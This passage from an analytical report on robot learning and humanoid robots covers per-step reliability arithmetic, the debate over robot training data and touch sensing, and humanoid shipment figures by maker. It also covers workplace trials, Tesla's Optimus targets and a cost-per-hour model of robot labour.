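| 2% | 82% | 36% |
| 1% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 88% |

The first halving barely changes the score on 50-step tasks, though the robot has become twice as reliable. Someone who tracked only these tasks would see a long flat start, then sudden progress, then a levelling off. Scores on 10-step tasks would show the improvement much earlier.

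The same arithmetic can be applied to Figure's result, which included a tidying task with 13 to 15 toys. If the robot completed that task at its overall rate of 56%, it would have succeeded with about 96% of toys. The comparison model, which completed 9% of tasks overall, would have succeeded with about 84% of toys at that rate. The sixfold gain in completed tasks would then correspond to about a fourfold fall in the failure rate per toy, from 16% to 4%.

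The steps in a real task aren't independent. If failures cluster in a few difficult homes, the robot will complete more tasks than the formula predicts. It can also do better by noticing mistakes and trying again, which is often possible after dropping a toy but not after breaking a glass.

Robots can be less reliable and still be useful when a failure on one job doesn't affect the next. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has recorded 22 years of robot data while sorting over 100 million packages, or about one every seven seconds. He says the machines drop a package a few times an hour, which would be less than 1% of the packages. A person picks it up, and the machine goes on to the next one.

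### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg argues that a shortage of data will delay general-purpose robots. He says a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset when he wrote contained about one year of recordings, which companies had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of robot data would take about 100,000 years.

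The reading time is about right, since a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 86,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3. But reading speed is an arbitrary way to compare text with robot data. An hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens, while an hour of teleoperation contains video from several cameras and thousands of motor positions. A VLA also starts from a model that has learned from the web what a towel is, so it may need less robot data than a language model needs text, or it may need more because errors are more likely to make a physical task fail.

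The assumption that only one year of recordings will be collected each year has already proved wrong. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, or about 11 years, less than a year after Goldberg's article. If the largest dataset grew by ten years of recordings annually, it would still take nearly 10,000 years to reach 100,000 years of recordings. It would take 13 years if the dataset doubled every year, and about four if it grew tenfold every year.

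About 440,000 people working 2,000 hours a year could collect all 877 million hours in one year. At $20 an hour, their wages would be about $18 billion, not counting the robots. Companies won't necessarily spend this much, but the obstacle would be cost rather than a wait of thousands of years.

What the training data covers matters as well as how many hours of it there are. Ambi has 22 years of data to Xiaomi's 11, but a robot would learn little from Ambi's data about making beds. Kadam and Parsa report that in experiments with RT-1, an early Google model, the variety of the data mattered more than the volume.

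### Whether other data can close the gap

Goldberg prefers to put robots to work and use the data they collect. He recommends combining learned models with older engineering methods, such as explicitly planning movements, so that robots become reliable enough to sell before they can do everything. This is how Ambi moved from sorting packages to stacking them. The approach depends on finding a series of profitable jobs, each similar enough to the last, and nobody knows whether such a series leads to general housework.

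Human video is easier to collect. Figure collects video of everyday activities for a dataset called Index. *Introducing Index* presents the dataset as Figure's answer to the data problem. Леви reports that more than 86,000 people contribute each week through phones and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That is about 2,100 years of video a year, so at that rate Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years. Each contributor would need to record about four hours a week, which is plausible.

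But the video doesn't contain motor commands or the forces in people's hands. Goldberg says researchers can't yet recover precise three-dimensional movements from ordinary video, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Figure's experiment is evidence that the video can still help. The company trained two models on the same data for the three chores. The one pretrained on Index completed 56% of the attempts, and the one that started from random values completed about 9%.

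The experiment compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had to learn vision from the chore data alone. Most VLAs, including the previous model, Helix 02, start from an existing vision-language model. A model built that way would have been a stronger baseline. The experiment therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than the usual kind.

Simulation also supplies data for handling objects, despite its errors. Kadam and Parsa report that Nvidia used 780,000 simulated movement sequences for its humanoid model GR00T N1, while Qwen-VLA used 7.2 million. Simulated data can complement real data if the model learns the general movement from simulation and the details of contact from real data.

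There is some evidence that more data improves performance. Kadam and Parsa say a model called LingBot-VLA kept improving as its pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, but this roughly sevenfold range is too narrow to show where the gains will level off. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, Figure claims to have measured a scaling law for transfer from human video to robots. Independent researchers would need to test this claim.

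The source of the training data also matters. Physical Intelligence removed different kinds of data from π0.5's training and found that data from other robots and places was important for success in new homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that understanding images and text can replace physical experience.

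### The argument about touch

Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data, so collecting more of it won't produce dexterity. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and store them in forms that kept the information people need. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch.

Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the smooth skin of a human hand, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it. A camera may not detect the slip until the object has moved, and the hand often blocks its view.

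He illustrates this with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

The experiment shows how much she relied on touch, but it doesn't show that dexterity is impossible without it. She still lit the match, and she had learned the skill with normal hands, so someone who had always worked without fingertip sensation might do better. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, which most robots can't do well. A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman born without touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that this woman's dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag and pick out the right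 object by feel.

Some robotics projects do collect touch data. Brooks himself describes an MIT device that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove and records movement and contact. Helix 02 uses fingertip sensors and palm cameras. These sensors are much cruder than skin, and Brooks's criticism still applies to the largest source of data, Index's videos, which contain no touch at all.

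Figure's results don't refute Brooks, because the three chores require little sense of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots trained by demonstration are precise to within one to three centimetres and can do little more with their fingers than open and close them. Holson says this is enough for folding towels. Figure allowed up to three minutes per towel and accepted corners up to an inch (2.5 centimetres) apart. Holson suggests harder tests, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Success at several of these with ordinary cameras would be much stronger evidence against Brooks.

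### Whether robots have reached a plateau

Running shows no plateau, since the half-marathon time fell by more than two-thirds between the only two races. Progress in handling objects is harder to judge because few tests have earlier results to compare against. The 9% and 56% scores come from two training methods tested in the same month, so the difference between them isn't a rate of progress. The most useful outside tests, such as PhAIL and VLA-REPLICA, appeared only in 2026.

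Leaderboards show a possible sign of stagnation. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a 2026 review of three of them, found no clear leader, and π0.5, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2025, was still second on one. A language model of that age would be far behind. The review suggests that π0.5 benefits from tens of thousands of hours of good robot data, which newer developers haven't yet matched, and that some tests may be too easy to separate the best models. In either case, the ranking would be weak evidence about the limits of the method.

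High scores on simulated tests are a poor guide for the same reason. Kadam and Parsa report that a better method of adapting the OpenVLA model raised its score on the LIBERO benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1%, but they cite evidence that some models with nearly perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. Because top LIBERO scores are already close to 100%, they will level off whether or not robots get better at handling unfamiliar objects.

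The clearest plateau is in the design of robot hands. Brooks points out that grippers with two parallel fingers were developed in the mid-1960s and are still the most common kind. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but he says none has been strong and durable enough for industrial use. Teleoperators can fold laundry with a simple gripper, which shows that better learning can get more out of one, but learning can't give the gripper a sense of touch.

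Robots' learned handling of objects fits the pattern of a slow early phase better than that of a plateau. The largest datasets grew about tenfold in a year, performance still improved with more data where developers measured it, and pretraining on human video brought a large gain. A method near its limit would not normally keep improving with more data. Skills that depend on touch may be at an even earlier stage, because both the sensors and the data have to improve before anyone can find out how much learning can improve these skills.

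## Whether humanoid robots are reaching paid work

Sales of humanoid robots are growing much faster than the robots' skill with their hands. Research firms estimate that makers shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 in 2025 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Most buyers wanted robots to study, rent out, collect data with or show to visitors. The few workplace trials with published results cover one or two simple tasks each, and the companies rarely disclose how often a person had to step in.

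### Who makes the robots and who buys them

The table combines Omdia's estimates for 2025, from TechNode (2026) and Robotics and Automation News (2026), with Counterpoint Research's (2026) estimates for the first half of 2026. The last column is Counterpoint's total for the third quarter multiplied by its market shares, both from IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report.

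| Maker | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | 7,000 | 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Galbot | – | 1,100 | 800 |
| Leju | 500 | 650 | – |
| Booster | – | – | 850 |
| All makers | 13,000 | 22,000 | 16,000 |

All six named companies are Chinese. Tesla, Figure and Agility, the best-known American makers, shipped about 150 robots each in 2025, according to Voronoi. IT Brief UK reports lower figures from the research firm IDC, which put Figure's and Agility's shipments in the tens and said Tesla was still testing its robot internally.

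The totals are also uncertain, although every count shows sales multiplying. CGTN reported that IDC counted about 18,000 robots in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, compared with 22,000 in another count. The firms may disagree about which machines qualify, since many "humanoids" have two arms on a wheeled base. Unitree claims in its share prospectus that it, not AgiBot, shipped the most in 2025.

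Unitree sells its humanoid robots mainly for research and education, which brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Commercial uses such as demonstrations brought in 17.4%, and industry 9%. These are the company's own figures, which Hernández Dalas (2026) takes from its stock exchange filings in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Live in the Future, reception and tour-guide work made up roughly 50–70% of the industrial revenue, leaving at most about 4.5% of humanoid revenue for manufacturing and inspection.

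According to Counterpoint, over 60% of the humanoid robots that all makers shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19% went to reception and guidance, 13% to factories and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses together received about 18%, or roughly 4,000 robots. Counterpoint has no separate category for homes, but these figures leave less than 3% for homes and all other uses combined.

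Rented robots can fall into more than one of these categories. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* describes leasing platforms, including one that AgiBot invested in, that supply robots for performances, shops and other uses. A robot that a rental company buys counts as one shipment whether customers hire it every day or twice a year.

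Smart Analytics Global gives a very different breakdown. Its founder, quoted in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), said that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. "Commercial" probably includes performances and reception work, so the two firms may be describing much the same market.

Rising sales to these buyers are weak evidence that humanoid robots do useful labour. A university can learn a lot from a robot that often drops things. A showroom robot can be worth its price if visitors stop to look at it, even if it couldn't do a receptionist's job. Companies that produce training data buy robots because robots still lack skills, so part of the demand is the industry's own research spending.

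A sale to a factory is better evidence of paid work, but still weak. The consulting firm Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) says that other existing machines can already do many of the simple jobs manufacturers give humanoids. It says manufacturers often deploy humanoids to develop the technology with the robot's maker, rather than to save money.

### What the robots did at work

The table covers three workplace trials and one home product. A dagger marks figures that come only from the maker, and a dash marks a missing figure.

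| Robot and site | Task | Hours | Output | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit, GXO warehouse in Georgia | Moving plastic boxes to a conveyor | – | Over 100,000 boxes by November 2025† | – |
| Figure 02, BMW plant in South Carolina | Loading metal parts for welding | About 1,250 | Over 90,000 parts | Goal of none per shift† |
| UBTech's Walker S2, Chinese factories | Stacking boxes, checking quality | – | 30–50% of a person's† | – |
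| 1X's Neo, homes | Household chores | – | – | Remote operators for chores it hasn't learned† |

The humanoid robot Digit has one of the longest-running paid jobs. GXO, a logistics company, agreed in 2024 to pay for a small fleet over several years. Digit lifts boxes off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor, in an area that people stay out of while it works. It moved 100,000 boxes over about 370 weekdays, or roughly 270 a day. A person moving one box every 20 seconds would finish 270 in an hour and a half. Digit may have stood idle on many of those days, so the average is a poor measure of its speed, but it does show that the job was small.

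Figure's trial is the best documented, partly because BMW later published the same totals for hours and parts. During ten-hour shifts, the robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture for welding. BMW built more than 30,000 cars with those parts, so the robot loaded about three per car. Figure reported a cycle time of 84 seconds. If the robot loaded three parts per cycle, it would have loaded 129 an hour working continuously, but the totals work out to an average of 72. Waiting for the production line could explain some of the difference.

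Figure reports that the robot placed more than 99% of parts correctly per shift and that its forearm failed more often than any other component. The company set a goal of zero interventions per shift but didn't publish the actual number. The trial shows that a humanoid can do one repetitive job on a working production line for months, but it leaves open whether the robot was cheaper than a person or an ordinary industrial arm.

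UBTech's chief brand officer told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks. That figure is easier to believe because it is less flattering. The company was aiming for 80% by 2027. Counterpoint lists Foxconn, Texas Instruments and Airbus among UBTech's customers, but several of the company's larger orders in 2025 came from centres that collect training data.

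Robots may be further along in retail. IT之家 reports that Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily operation in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. Data on how often the robots make errors or need human help would show how much of the work they do alone.

1X began taking orders for its Neo robot in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it that month, a person remotely controlled it for every chore she saw. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X plans to use such sessions to train Neo, so teleoperation could be temporary. Until then, customers are mostly paying for a remote worker who operates a slow robot. If that worker earned $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would pay for only about 25 hours of work.

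### Tesla's targets

Tesla has published more ambitious targets for its robot, Optimus, than any other maker, and has missed most of those whose deadlines have passed. All the results below come from Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk.

| Target set | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Robots for use in Tesla's own factories in 2025 | No useful factory work by January 2026 |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026 | High-volume line started by October 2026, with no outside sales |
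| January 2025 | 10,000 robots in 2025 | "Several hundred" by January 2026 |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Fortune (2026) reports the first two targets, and International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026) compares the 10,000 figure with the result. According to Electrek, Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing useful factory work, although Tesla had claimed "real work" almost two years earlier. He said the robot was still in research and development.

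In October 2026, Tesla told shareholders that it had started its high-volume Optimus line in Fremont, California. According to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), it did not give a number of robots or a price. The first robots will go to an internal training programme, which Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* puts at 10,000 to 20,000 robots. Tesla could therefore soon build as many humanoids as the whole industry shipped in 2025 without any of them doing paid work.

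Musk says that production follows an S-curve with a shallow start. Factories usually do start slowly, and Optimus has about 10,000 new parts with no existing supply chain, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk admet qu'Optimus est le produit le plus dur à fabriquer* (2026). But a failing product would also start slowly. The target of 20,000 robots a week, which ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) dates to the end of 2027, is easier to test. To reach it, output would have to double about every eight weeks for 14 months if Tesla was making 100 a week in October 2026, or about every 14 weeks if it was making 1,000.

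Musk also has a financial stake in the forecast. *Elon Musk is betting Tesla’s future isn’t about cars at all* (Gold, 2026) reports that he can't collect his full pay package of almost $1 trillion unless Tesla delivers a million robots within ten years.

### Which obstacles have eased

In September 2025 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum listed four obstacles to selling humanoids at the scale their makers promised: demand, battery life, reliability and safety. By late 2026 two of them had eased somewhat.

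The biggest problem was lack of demand. Melonie Wise, who had just left her job as Agility's chief product officer, told the magazine that nobody had found a job that would need several thousand humanoids at one site. The nearest case since then is the theme park operator Chimelong, where AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots across its parks in China by the end of 2026, IT之家 reports. So demand has grown for robots that greet and guide visitors, but Counterpoint still describes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

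Batteries are now more of an expense than a barrier to paid work. Roland Berger gives running times of two to eight hours per charge and an industry target of 16 hours by 2028. UBTech has shown its Walker S2 robot changing its own battery in about three minutes, which would let a robot work through a shift if the factory bought spare batteries.

Reliability has improved less. Roland Berger says advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use. In October 2026, Musk said Tesla still had to improve reliability and service life, among other things.

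Safety rules may take longest. A worker can usually make an industrial arm safe by pressing a button that cuts its power. A two-legged robot has to run its motors constantly to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the worker. It needs a controlled way to sit or lie down, and regulators need a way to test that this works even when something has broken. An International Organization for Standardization committee is working on rules for robots that must balance actively. Roland Berger describes safety certification for humanoids as undefined and expects new standards to take at least two or three years.

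Makers can avoid much of this problem by replacing the legs with a heavy wheeled base, which stays upright without power. These robots can't climb stairs, but few factory jobs require it. IDC (2026) expects wheeled humanoids to be among the fastest-growing types.

### What an hour of robot labour costs

Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for robots priced at $20,000 to $30,000. A $25,000 robot would have to work 12,500 hours, or about three years of two shifts a day, for its purchase price alone to average $2 an hour. That would leave nothing for human help, and if a worker costs $30 an hour, four minutes of help per hour would double the cost.

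A fairer comparison is the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

cost = (P / (L × H × u) + s × w) / q

P is the robot's price and L is its working life in years. The employer schedules the robot to work H hours a year, and its uptime, u, is the fraction of those hours in which it works. Each hour of robot work takes a fraction s of an hour of a person's time, at a labour cost of w per hour. The robot's output is a fraction q of a person's.

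Suppose a robot costs $50,000, lasts three years, is scheduled for 4,000 hours a year and works 80% of them. It needs 15 minutes of human help per hour, at $30 an hour, and does half as much work as a person. The output figure is the top of UBTech's range, and the other inputs are assumptions. The purchase price comes to $5.21 per hour worked and the help to $7.50, for a total of $12.71. Because the robot takes two hours to do what a person does in one, that work costs $25.42, slightly less than a person costs. The table shows the cost when one input changes at a time.

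| Change | Cost of a person-hour's work |
|---|---|
| None | $25.42 |
| Uptime of 95% instead of 80% | $23.77 |
| Half the price, or twice the working life | $20.21 |
| Half as much human help | $17.92 |
| A free robot | $15.00 |
| Output equal to a person's | $12.71 |
| A full-time remote operator | $70.42 |

The robot's output affects the cost most, followed by the amount of human help it needs. Doubling the output saves more than getting the robot for free. Repairs would add to all of these figures except the one for a free robot with free parts. If a pair of hands cost $10,000 and lasted a year, replacing them would add about $6 to the figure in the first row.

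The formula also gives the highest price at which a robot costs no more than the person it replaces, which is (q − s) × w × L × H × u. The next table keeps the other assumptions and adds a labour cost of $8 an hour, which is closer to the cost in a Chinese factory.

| Output, compared with a person | Human help per hour | Highest price at $30 an hour | Highest price at $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
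| 30% | 15 minutes | $14,400 | $3,800 |
| 50% | 15 minutes | $72,000 | $19,200 |
| 50% | 3 minutes | $130,000 | $35,000 |
| 80% | 3 minutes | $216,000 | $58,000 |

A robot that takes up as much of a person's time as it saves is not worth buying, however low hardware prices fall. But a skilled robot could be worth buying at several times today's prices.

eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports from Unitree's prospectus that the average price of the company's humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. Part of that drop came from selling smaller models, which can't do heavier work. Lower prices can still increase adoption without better skills where buyers don't care how much work a robot does, as in laboratories, performances and reception. Those markets are limited too, because a city needs only so many robots for performances.

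Cheap remote labour is the other exception. With an operator who earns $5 an hour in another country, the robot in the example would deliver a person-hour of work for about $20, even with no autonomy. Lower hardware prices would then help move jobs between countries without any improvement in the robots' autonomy. The economics are worse in homes, where a robot stands idle most of the day. A $20,000 Neo that works one hour a day for three years costs about $18 per hour of work, before operator wages.

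### Optimistic and sceptical forecasts

Short-term sales forecasts have mostly been conservative. Counterpoint predicted in August that 2026 shipments would exceed 50,000. That now requires only 12,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, fewer than in the third. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 for the year and half a million in 2030. Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million in 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026). The 2030 and 2035 forecasts both imply growth of about 70% a year.

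Roland Berger's baseline forecast is a market of $300 billion in 2035. Counterpoint estimates the 2025 market at just over $500 million, so revenue would have to grow about 90% a year for a decade. Roland Berger's optimistic case of $750 billion would require revenue to slightly more than double every year. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the bank RBC puts the potential market in 2050 at $9 trillion. Sales for performances and research could hardly support sums like these, so the forecasts depend on robots becoming good at ordinary work. Roland Berger thinks robots need another five to ten years to handle open-ended environments.

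Sceptics have also made mistakes. State of AI forecast that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, and investors valued Figure at $39 billion. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecasters had expected robots without a proven use not to attract money. They now think they misjudged investors but may still be right that the robots lack a proven use.

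Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that today's humanoids will learn dexterity, expects there to be plenty of machines called humanoids in 15 years, but with wheels and specialised arms. He thinks most of the money going into today's designs will be wasted. This forecast is harder to refute with sales figures, because growing sales of wheeled robots would support both his view and that of optimists who count shipments.

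Tesla missed its 2025 production target for Optimus, which would be evidence of a technical plateau only if some measure of the robot's abilities had stopped improving. Tesla publishes no such measure. Sales could also collapse while robots' skills improved. Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) reports that Unitree's shares fell by more than half from their peak after its August 2026 listing, although its revenue rose 70% in the third quarter. If investors stopped paying for data centres full of robots, shipments would flatten for a financial reason.

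The next test is Counterpoint's January 2026 forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of new robots in 2027, reported in another Gizmochina (2026) article. Factories and warehouses took 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple. If it doesn't, output per hour at existing sites would help to show why. A rise from UBTech's 30–50% towards its goal of 80% would suggest that the obstacle was price, safety rules or weak demand. If output stayed the same through several generations of robots from several makers, the robots' ability to do those jobs would have plateaued.
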